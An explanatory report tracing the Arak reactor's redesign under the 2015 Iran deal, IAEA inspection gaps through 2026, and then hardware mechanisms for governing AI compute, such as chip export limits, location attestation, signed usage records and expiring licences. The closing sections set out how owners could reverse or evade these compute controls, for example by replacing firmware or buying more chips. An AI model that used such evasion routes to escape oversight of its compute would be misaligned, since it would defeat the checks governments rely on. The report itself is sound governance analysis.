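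If Iran unloaded the fuel early, each load would yield less than 1.1 kg of plutonium, so Iran would need more than seven loads to reach 8 kg. Each load contains about 310 kg of enriched uranium. Annex I limited Iran's stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains only about 200 kg of uranium. Finished fuel did not count towards this limit if the other parties agreed that Iran could not readily convert it back. Inspectors would also see the repeated refuelling and the heavy use of fuel. The agreed design therefore makes weapon-grade plutonium slow and conspicuous to produce, but not impossible.

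Iran could also have made plutonium by placing uranium targets in the irradiation channels. The spare neutrons that make the new core good for producing isotopes would work equally well for this. *Plutonium* argues that targets would increase production only modestly and that inspectors would readily detect them. But detection depends on inspectors having access, as the research-reactor cases showed.

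Christensen and colleagues proposed a way to check the fuel without entering the building, using a 10-to-15-tonne antineutrino detector placed against the outside wall. Inspectors would use it to measure how quickly the share of fissions from plutonium rises, which happens faster in natural uranium than in enriched fuel. They could tell natural uranium from fuel enriched to 3 percent within about 160 days, with 90 percent confidence. A single reading would not be enough, because the share rises over time in both fuels and a young natural core can look like an older enriched one.

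A 40 MW reactor with natural uranium could make about 6 kg of plutonium in that time, by the rule of thumb, so the method would be too slow to be the main check. Inspectors can identify the fuel much sooner by examining it before it goes into the core. A detector would be more useful after a period when inspectors had no access. If it could filter out background radiation, it could show within about a week whether the operator had replaced an entire irradiated core in the original reactor.

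### How hard the change would be to reverse

Ahmad and colleagues estimated that Iran would need at least a year to obtain plutonium for a weapon from a converted reactor. It would have to make about 2,700 natural-uranium fuel rods, load them in place of the enriched fuel, run the reactor at 40 MW for nine months and then spend months separating the plutonium. Inspectors would quickly notice the change of fuel. By comparison, the researchers cited an estimate that Iran's enrichment plants could at the time have produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in well under six months.

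This estimate was for their own proposal, which kept the original core vessel. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2014), in *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*, considered that unacceptable. Most of the vessel's roughly 175 channels would be empty and could hold natural uranium, and the original heat exchangers could still handle 40 MW. Iran might openly restore the original design, perhaps by claiming that the converted reactor was unsafe, and produce plutonium under inspection until it chose to break out. They wanted any reversal to take years, and preferred a light-water reactor of no more than 10 MW. If the heavy-water reactor stayed, they wanted at least a new vessel sized for the smaller core.

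The negotiators accepted the demand for a new vessel, but Annex I does not mention the heat exchangers. It requires Iran to reuse as much of the existing equipment as possible, and the attachment lists a maximum flow of 610 kg per second for the main coolant pipes. In the original design, the water warmed by about 20°C as it passed through the core. With the same temperature rise, the maximum flow would carry away about 51 MW, so the pipes would not have limited the reactor to 20 MW. Israel's Dimona reactor was originally rated at 26 MW, and analysts believe it later ran at 70 MW or more. Arak's small core would have made such an increase harder, but inspectors would still have needed to monitor the power.

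For the agreed design, *Plutonium* estimates that making and installing a new core would take 1.5 to 2.5 years once the reactor had run and become intensely radioactive. Iran would then need to run the reactor on natural uranium for about nine months and, by the IAEA's assumptions, spend one to three months separating the plutonium. The total is about 2.3 to 3.5 years, which largely meets the critics' standard. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, also said that the new design was more efficient for research and that, to have a reactor of the original type, Iran would have to build one from scratch somewhere else.

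Running the reactor would also make it more dangerous to bomb, because an attack could spread radioactive material. Albright and colleagues thought this danger would protect Iran if it decided to restore the old design. Several other restraints would have weakened after 15 years. Iran promised to send Arak's spent fuel out of the country for the reactor's lifetime, but its pledge not to reprocess spent fuel would have become only a statement of intent after those 15 years.

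The longer estimates apply only to a finished reactor. *Biden Administration Should Ascertain the Status of Iran's Arak Reactor* (2021), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that the deal would not prevent plutonium production unless the United States confirmed that Iran had made permanent changes to the design. An unfinished reactor makes no plutonium, so the danger was not immediate. But until Iran installed the smaller core, the main physical obstacles to restoring the original design were the loss of the old vessel and the halt in fuel production, and Iran could overcome both by making a new vessel and new fuel.

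## The Arak reactor since 2016

Governments lifted most nuclear sanctions on Iran on 16 January 2016, after Iran had disabled the reactor's old core vessel and taken other agreed steps. The same day, the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had removed the vessel and filled its openings with concrete. Inspectors had verified that the vessel was "not usable for a future nuclear application". The agency also confirmed that Iran was no longer building the reactor to its original design and was neither making nor testing natural-uranium fuel for that design.

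Two days earlier, the Iranian spokesman Behrouz Kamalvandi had described the work in a television interview translated by MEMRI, a US group that monitors Middle Eastern media. He said the other side had at first wanted Iran to cut the vessel into pieces, but Iran kept it whole, "as a symbol of our nuclear industry", and put cement only into the openings. He complained that people had misunderstood this. Whether the vessel was cut up or had its openings filled hardly matters to inspectors, because a vessel with blocked channels can't hold fuel.

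### The spare tubes

In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the tubes that hold the fuel inside the reactor vessel. He said Iran had not told the negotiators because they would have asked it to fill those tubes with cement too. Critics of the deal took this as proof that Iran had planned all along to restore the original reactor.

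Salehi's statement and the IAEA's confirmation can both be true, because inspectors had verified the condition of one vessel without verifying that Iran owned no other parts. Annex I of the 2015 deal did not require Iran to declare spares, and tubes do not appear in safeguards accounts because they are not nuclear material.

The spares would have saved Iran some time, but probably not much. It would still have needed a new tank to put them in, installed in a building that inspectors regularly visited. Salehi also had a political reason to stress how easily Iran could go back, since opponents at home accused him of pouring concrete into a national achievement.

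### Rebuilding without the United States

China and the United States jointly chaired the international working group on the redesign, and in April 2017 Chinese and Iranian companies signed a first contract for the engineering. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, giving up its say over the reactor's final design. Britain replaced it as co-chair. The United States continued to exempt foreign companies working at Arak from its sanctions until 2020, after which any company that helped Iran risked losing its American business.

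Iran began to drop its commitments exactly a year after the American withdrawal, starting with the limits on its stocks of heavy water and enriched uranium. It also threatened to return the reactor to its original design, though inspectors never reported that it had done so. Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether on 23 February 2021.

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspectors did not lose everything. The May edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists when they had last carried out each check:

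| Subject | Access after February 2021 | Last check |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor | Kept | 14 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuel | Kept | 17 May 2025 |
| Three declared sites relevant to reprocessing, including the Tehran reactor | Kept | 17–20 May 2025 |
| Heavy-water plant and heavy-water stocks | Lost | February 2021 |
| Shielded cells at two places, under rules specific to the deal | Lost | February 2021 |
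| Uranium concentrate | Lost | February 2021 |
| Wider access under the Additional Protocol | Lost | February 2021 |

The safeguards agreement covers nuclear material and nuclear facilities, and heavy water is legally neither. The 2015 deal let inspectors monitor it anyway, because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs heavy water or graphite. From February 2021 the agency could only monitor the heavy water plant by satellite, which showed that it was still operating.

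In June 2022 Iran also removed all the surveillance equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge over Iran's heavy water, uranium concentrate and centrifuges. Inspectors could still measure the heavy water Iran showed them, but they had no record of how much the plant had made in four years, so they couldn't tell whether that was all of it.

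At the reactor, the more serious loss was outside review of the design. Inspectors could still compare the building with Iran's declaration, but Iran no longer accepted that other governments had to approve the design it declared.

### The reactor in May 2025

Inspectors last visited on 14 May 2025, when they saw minor civil construction under way and no significant change since the previous quarter. Iran had once expected to commission the reactor in 2023, but in August 2024 it told the IAEA that it would commission the reactor in 2025 and start operating it in 2026. In its entry, the agency did not mention whether a new core vessel was in place.

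Iran planned to commission the reactor with dummy fuel assemblies, which let engineers test how the fuel fits and how coolant flows around it before they load uranium. Iran had already made the dummy assemblies to its own design, called IR-20. If the name follows the same pattern as IR-40, it refers to a power of 20 MW, the limit in the agreed design.

Iran was also making the real fuel. In May 2024 it began converting 650 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched up to 5 percent, into uranium dioxide for the reactor. The hexafluoride contains about 440 kg of uranium, and the agreed core needs about 310 kg. By 23 May 2025 the fuel factory had received 368 kg of uranium and turned 129 kg into pellets, enough for about two-fifths of a core of the agreed size.

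The 2015 deal limited the fuel to 3.67 percent uranium-235. "Up to 5 percent" is a category in the IAEA's accounts, so the actual enrichment may have been lower. If it was 5 percent, a core of the agreed size would contain about 15 kg of uranium-235 instead of 11 kg. At the same power, this core would make slightly less plutonium, but the plutonium would stay weapon-grade for somewhat longer. The core would also start with more spare neutrons, which an operator could use to irradiate targets.

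The extra enrichment therefore made a fairly small difference to plutonium production. It mattered more that nobody outside Iran had approved the fuel. The deal required an international partnership to make the first core load abroad, but Iran was making it alone.

### Two buildings and two rounds of attacks

The reactor and the heavy-water plant stand near each other at Khondab, close to Arak, and press reports often confuse them. The plant produces heavy water by separating it from ordinary water and has never held nuclear fuel.

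| | Reactor | Heavy-water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Status under safeguards | Declared nuclear facility | Not a nuclear facility |
| June 2025 | Hit while under construction and without nuclear material | Key buildings damaged, and production stopped |
| March 2026 | No attack listed by the IAEA | Severe damage after an attack that Iran dated to 27 March |

The IAEA assessed the June 2025 damage from commercial satellite images, according to the September edition of its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It identified the March 2026 damage the same way, two days after the reported attack. Such images can show a hole in a roof but not the condition of the equipment below it. The IAEA wrote in June 2026 that it had not entered the reactor since 14 May 2025 and that Iran had not yet confirmed the reactor's status.

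The damage to the plant has probably stopped Iran from making more heavy water for now, but no one can infer from the damage how much Iran already had or where it was.

### The Cairo agreement

When Israel began its attacks on 13 June 2025, the IAEA stopped all inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. The agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July, after the fighting ended, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the agency until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions were met.

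On 9 September, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. For the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected, the agency would give advance notice and inspect as before. For the damaged ones, Iran would first report on the buildings and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time", and the two sides would then discuss access.

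The first part of this arrangement took effect slowly. The agency promptly notified Iran of planned visits to four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven inspections in Isfahan, but Iran at first allowed access only to the Tehran Research Reactor. According to the IAEA, inspectors had visited seven of the 13 undamaged facilities by 12 November and none of the eight damaged ones. Iran had not delivered the report on the damaged facilities.

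The 2015 deal's "snapback" procedure allowed a party to restore the earlier United Nations resolutions against Iran. Britain, France and Germany used it, and the resolutions applied again from 28 September. Iranian officials declared the Cairo agreement void but, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, did not formally notify the IAEA. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium stocks, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

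Inspections continued at the undamaged sites. By 27 February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into 12 of the 13 at least once, and the remaining one was a power plant in the early stages of construction. The damaged sites, including the Arak reactor, stayed closed to inspectors. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped work throughout the country.

### Can a state refuse inspectors because it is under attack?

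Iran set out its main argument in a letter of 2 February 2026, which the IAEA quotes. Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that inspections would conflict with its essential security. It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran's duty to cooperate under Article 3 of its safeguards agreement could not depend on the threats being removed. He offered to discuss special arrangements for the damaged sites, but Iran did not accept.

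Iran has a valid security concern, because an inspection report on a bombed site would show what had survived, and the governments that bombed it could use the report to choose their next targets. As the first strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had adopted "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Those measures may have included moving uranium, and any location Iran declared could leak.

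Iran's conduct makes "impracticable" hard to accept, though, because inspection was possible when Iran wanted it. Iran admitted inspectors to a site in Tehran and a waste store at Karaj within two weeks of the February letter, and to Bushehr in June 2026, weeks after reporting attacks there. The agency accepts that work must stop during attacks, so the dispute is over the long periods between them. In a statement published in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western powers pointed out that the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away.

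In mid-June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi then announced that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By November inspectors had still seen only Bushehr.

Iran also objects that the agency has not condemned the strikes. Mohammad Eslami, who now heads the atomic energy organisation, repeated this on 29 November 2026 (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026). Grossi had come fairly close to condemning them on the first day of the 2025 attacks, when he declared that nuclear facilities must never be attacked and cited resolutions of the agency's members under which such attacks violate international law. Even if he should have gone further, the safeguards agreement does not make inspections depend on what the director general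 says about a war.

### Referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 members voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The referral followed from the board's finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks. That finding was about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, so the referral did not concern the Arak reactor or, directly, the bombed sites. The IAEA's statute requires the board to report such a finding. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by the resolution's sponsors, explains that the board put off reporting in June 2025 to give Iran time to change course,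 and put it off again that September. The resolution also backed a diplomatic settlement, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes.

The referral has had little visible effect. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)), but did not get it.

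He was more conciliatory in his report of 13 November, which suggested "incremental steps" that could lead back to normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). He also repeated that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. At the next board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

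### Which gaps inspectors could still close

The most dangerous gap in the agency's knowledge concerns Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. By November 2026 the agency had not checked this stock for 17 months, although it aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

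Satellite images are of limited help. In February 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but nobody outside Iran could tell what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to verify the contents of the complex, and Iran replied that the complex had been attacked.

Inspectors may still be able to close this gap, unlike the one in the heavy-water record. They have a good starting figure, because they had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. If Iran declares where the uranium is now and inspectors can measure it, they may be able to account for most of it. Some may be under rubble, and any shortfall would be difficult to explain because nobody was monitoring the uranium when the bombs fell.

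The reactor should be easier to check than either. It had never run, so it contained no plutonium, and as of May 2025 it held no nuclear material. Inspectors who returned would mainly need to repeat the design verification to find out what stood there, without having to reconstruct years of operation as they did at Yongbyon. The fuel pellets are a separate problem, because Iran made them at a factory in Isfahan that was also damaged and that inspectors can't enter.

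### What the agreed design still guaranteed

Once Iran stopped cooperating, the concrete in the old reactor vessel's channels was the only part of the redesign that remained effective without anyone's consent. It stays in place whether or not inspectors check it. But Iran could make another vessel, and may already have some of the parts.

The smaller core offered less protection because Iran had not finished the reactor, so engineers could still install a large vessel without removing anything radioactive. They would also have to repair the bomb damage, make several tonnes of natural-uranium fuel, run the reactor for about nine months and separate the plutonium. That would probably take years, but most of the delay would come from the bombing and the unfinished construction. No inspector has assessed the damage.

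The commitments to export spent fuel and not to reprocess it ended in practice when Iran left the deal. The restored United Nations resolutions have replaced them on paper with stricter rules, which require Iran to suspend all reprocessing and all work on heavy-water projects, including the reactor that Iran was promised help to build under the 2015 deal. Iran considers the resolutions void, and the agency cannot verify whether it is complying.

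Iran has little reason to make plutonium for a weapon at Arak while it may still have hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The reactor would become more important if that uranium were destroyed or removed from the country. Inspectors would then want to know whether the building held a new reactor vessel and which design it followed. They could probably find out in a single visit, if Iran let them in, because the fuel in the original core was about three times as tall as in the agreed one.

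## AI chips designed or altered to limit what they can do

The redesign of the Arak reactor limited its plutonium output by changing its fuel, power and core. Governments might limit AI through hardware too, because training a leading model takes far more computing than any one chip can supply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in typical training, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. At that lower rate, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach the EU's threshold, but 10,000 could reach it in about a month.

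Those 10,000 chips have to work as a single machine. Each one processes part of the data or holds part of the model, and they constantly exchange results over fast links. An agreement could therefore limit how fast a chip computes, exchanges data with other chips, or reads its memory. US export rules have used all three limits since 2022.

### Chips redesigned for export

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a threshold for computing performance and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) on its links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links, and then the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both ran AI calculations as fast as the originals.

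Skilled engineers could work around the H800's slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, partly by writing software that used the links more efficiently.

By then BIS had changed the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original controls in October 2023, dropping the limit on links and relying on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

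TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,830. The new limit was 4,800, and lower for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which computes far more slowly than the H100 but has equally fast links and faster memory. The table gives approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications.

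| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| A800 (for China) | 4,990 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H800 (for China) | 15,830 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| H20 (for China) | 2,370 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,830 | 900 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |

The H20 is weak for training but good for inference, because generating text depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the model from memory. In April 2025 US officials required a licence for the H20 as well, citing its memory and link speeds, and they began granting licences that summer.

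The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules further on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits without redesign. The rule sets no limit on link speed, though exporters must declare it. The performance at which a sale to China became hard to license had risen more than fourfold in just over three years. The change has had little commercial effect so far. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

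The January rule also introduced a form of inspection. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of its own choosing and certify that the chips' performance, memory and links do not exceed the declared figures. The exporter must explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch, much as a state must report changes to a reactor. But the laboratory tests the chips only once, before export, so its certificate cannot show what happens to them afterwards.

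Export limits also don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other restricted countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that data centres serving such companies must identify their end users, and that the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

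The same rule formally withdrew the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a broader set of controls issued in the last days of the Biden administration but never enforced. US policy now depends less on chips slowed down for China and more on knowing where ordinary chips are and who uses them.

### Limits on links between groups of chips

An export variant leaves the factory with its limits already set. Researchers have also proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip or its firmware (its built-in control software) that report or restrict how an owner uses the chip after buying it. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rated each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Ansari alone made these judgements from published work, without a panel of experts,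 but chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

One proposal would let chips communicate at full speed only within a fixed group, or pod, and slow their connections to everything outside it. A small company could still use a pod for research or inference, but nobody could combine hundreds of pods to train a very large model. BIS asked for comments on a limit of 1 GB/s outside the pod. A verifier would check which chips belonged to each pod and measure the traffic between pods.

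A model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending a full update at 1 GB/s takes 20 seconds. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds or faster, so the limit would make training much slower.

Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model of about that size, trained it on computers across several continents, synchronising them once every 38 minutes. A 20-second transfer each time would have lengthened training by less than 1 percent. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same transfer would take more than half an hour, so the limit might still hinder the largest projects, but developers could compress the updates or divide each transfer among the chips in a pod.

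Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Chips can already communicate quickly within a pod, but none enforces a slower speed outside it. Ansari therefore rates this mechanism as speculative and thinks limits on cluster size that use equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner.

### Location reports

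Location reporting is closer to use. Customs officers can find plutonium with a radiation detector, but a smuggled chip gives off nothing unusual. Under this proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

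A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A chip can seem further away than it is if the network is slow, but it can't seem closer.

A verifier can use the method to confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, as long as the secret key is still inside the chip. The method does not by itself restrict what the chip can do. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term. A version that could withstand a determined owner's tampering still needs research.

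Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run the software. Fleet Intelligence estimates location from data about the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, and the Commerce Department can use it in audits (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or penalise violations.

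The US Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track advanced chips abroad and tell the government if they suspect diversion. In November 2026 the Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

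The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the launch of Fleet Intelligence makes his account believable, at least where customers cooperate. Tracking chips whose owners want to hide them is harder, and neither side has shown publicly that it can be done.

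The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text a House committee passed in March accepts several alternatives, including "periodic" audits. Owners who know when auditors are coming could move chips beforehand, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The nuclear comparison is only partly right, because the IAEA normally announces its visits and relies on seals and cameras between them.

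### Signed records of use

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. For that, some researchers want chips to keep records of their work and sign them cryptographically, so that the owner cannot alter them unnoticed. One proposal, by Yonadav Shavit, would work roughly as follows:

1. While a model trains, the chip's firmware occasionally computes a short fingerprint of the model's parameters and stores it.
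2. Inspectors later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer declares which training runs produced them and supplies the data and code.
4. The verifier repeats a few segments of the training on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the results match.

The records would not restrict anything directly, but a developer who exceeded an agreed limit would have to explain fingerprints that did not match any declared training run. Inspectors would also need to know how much computing each chip had done in total, for the same reason they want to know how long a reactor ran. Otherwise, a developer could declare one training run truthfully and hide another.

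Nvidia's H100 already has parts of this system. It has keys that Nvidia sets permanently during manufacture, runs only firmware with a valid signature, and can issue a signed report of the firmware it is running, which is called attestation. It also has counters for operations, memory use and traffic. But Nvidia built the attestation features for cloud customers who wanted to protect their data, and the counters for engineers looking for faults. Neither purpose requires protection against an owner with physical access to the chip, who would be the main concern for a treaty's inspectors.

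Scale is another difficulty, because Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support work spread over several chips, according to research that Ansari cites, although the company had indicated that it would. Ansari classes attestation for treaty purposes, on-chip counting and proof of training as research. Shavit leaves a provably secure and efficient version of his protocol to future work.

### Licences that expire

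A chip could also require a digital licence that covers a limited period or number of operations and that an authority would have to renew. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down drastically. A design from the American research organisation RAND would reduce the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance, so 10,000 chips with expired licences would provide about as much computing power as 100 licensed ones.

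James Petrie has proposed building the check into thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would need to be larger to include defences against physical attack.

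If a state stopped cooperating under a system of expiring licences, its chips would shut down within weeks or months. Safeguards cannot disable equipment this way, so North Korea and Iran still had working equipment to use as they wished after they ended inspections. The length of the licence matters, because 10,000 H100s with a month left on their licences could still complete the training run described above.

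The same feature makes licences hard for governments to accept, because whoever renews them could disable another country's hospitals, banks or research as easily as a forbidden training run. One proposal is to require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail what would happen if one of them refused for unrelated reasons. The IAEA has never had the power to switch off a reactor remotely. Ansari considers remote disablement technically a research problem and politically speculative, and quotes an earlier review that called such enforcement "highly speculative".

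A verifier would still have to confirm, probably by testing a sample, that chips without a valid licence had stopped working. It would also have to guard its signing keys, since a stolen key could authorise every chip in the system.

### Enclosures that reveal tampering

Records and licences can be trusted only if the hardware that holds the keys is secure. A proposal called FlexHEG would put the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure. The processor would examine everything entering and leaving the chip, apply the agreed rules and produce signed records. If sensors detected a break-in, the processor would erase its keys and might also burn out tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

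Inspectors could examine the enclosure for damage, as they examine an IAEA seal, and test whether the processor still had its keys. They could also take a few units apart. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect the first ones to compromise on security and think that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has yet measured how much passing all the chip's traffic through a second processor would slow it.

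Ansari argues that the enclosure does not have to be unbreakable. Companies looking to save money would mostly try to alter software, which signed firmware can largely prevent. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but it would have to repeat this painstaking work on thousands of chips without leaving traces. The greater danger is that a government secretly alters the design or the factory's output, so that every chip has the same hidden flaw from the start.

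### How quickly a limit could be reversed

The agreed Arak design relied on physical limits that software could not remove, and reversing a finished conversion would have taken years. Some chip limits are also physical, but most proposed ones depend at least partly on firmware and cryptographic keys.

| Limit | Where it sits | How someone might undo it | What a verifier might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
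| Lower peak performance | Silicon, if the maker leaves out circuits or disables them permanently | Buy more chips | Unexpected purchases or power use |
| Slower links outside a pod | Mainly firmware | Replace the firmware | Heavy traffic between pods, or a failed attestation |
| Location reports | Software, and a key in silicon | Stop reporting | Late or missing replies |
| Signed records | Firmware, and a key in silicon | Falsify or suppress records | Gaps, or totals that do not match power use |
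| Expiring licence | Circuits, firmware and keys | Bypass the check | A chip that works after its licence ends |
| Sealed enclosure | Physical casing and sensors | Break in | Damage or erased keys |

A chip with fewer working circuits cannot regain them through an update. Nvidia said in 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the export limit. But a customer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), about seven H20s equal one H100, though they cost more and use more electricity. A limit on each chip is therefore weak without a limit on how many chips a buyer gets. The January 2026 rule limits quantity by capping the combined TPP of a chip model's exports to China at half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.

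Limits in software can fail much faster. In early 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company said the limit depended on a secure exchange between software, firmware and silicon. Weeks later it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. The chip accepted the driver as genuine, so customers did not have to attack anything. An AI agreement would face the same risk if the state under inspection, or a company under its control, could sign the firmware.

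Removing a software limit from an AI chip doesn't leave the signs that can reveal a change to a reactor, such as a new core vessel, a fuel shipment or construction visible in satellite photos. Inspectors would have to rely on data reported by the chip, tests of sampled chips, or external measurements of power use and network traffic. An owner with 10,000 unlocked H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a month, so inspectors who visit every three months, as they do at Bushehr, might arrive after the owner had trained the model and copied it elsewhere.

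The limits would also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same AI performance from less computing, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or improve a finished model with less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it.

### Can an inspector trust a secret design?

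Inspectors can check a reactor's design by walking through it with drawings and a tape measure. An AI chip is harder to check because it has tens of billions of parts too small to see, and its maker regards the design as one of its most valuable secrets.

The simplest approach is to test what the chip does without looking inside, as the American laboratories do under the January rule. Such tests can show how fast a chip runs under the test conditions, but they cannot rule out a hidden mode that the owner activates later. A laboratory testing chips for export has little reason to look for one, because Nvidia gains nothing by hiding extra performance from its customers. A state that built chips for its own use under a treaty might gain a great deal from hidden performance.

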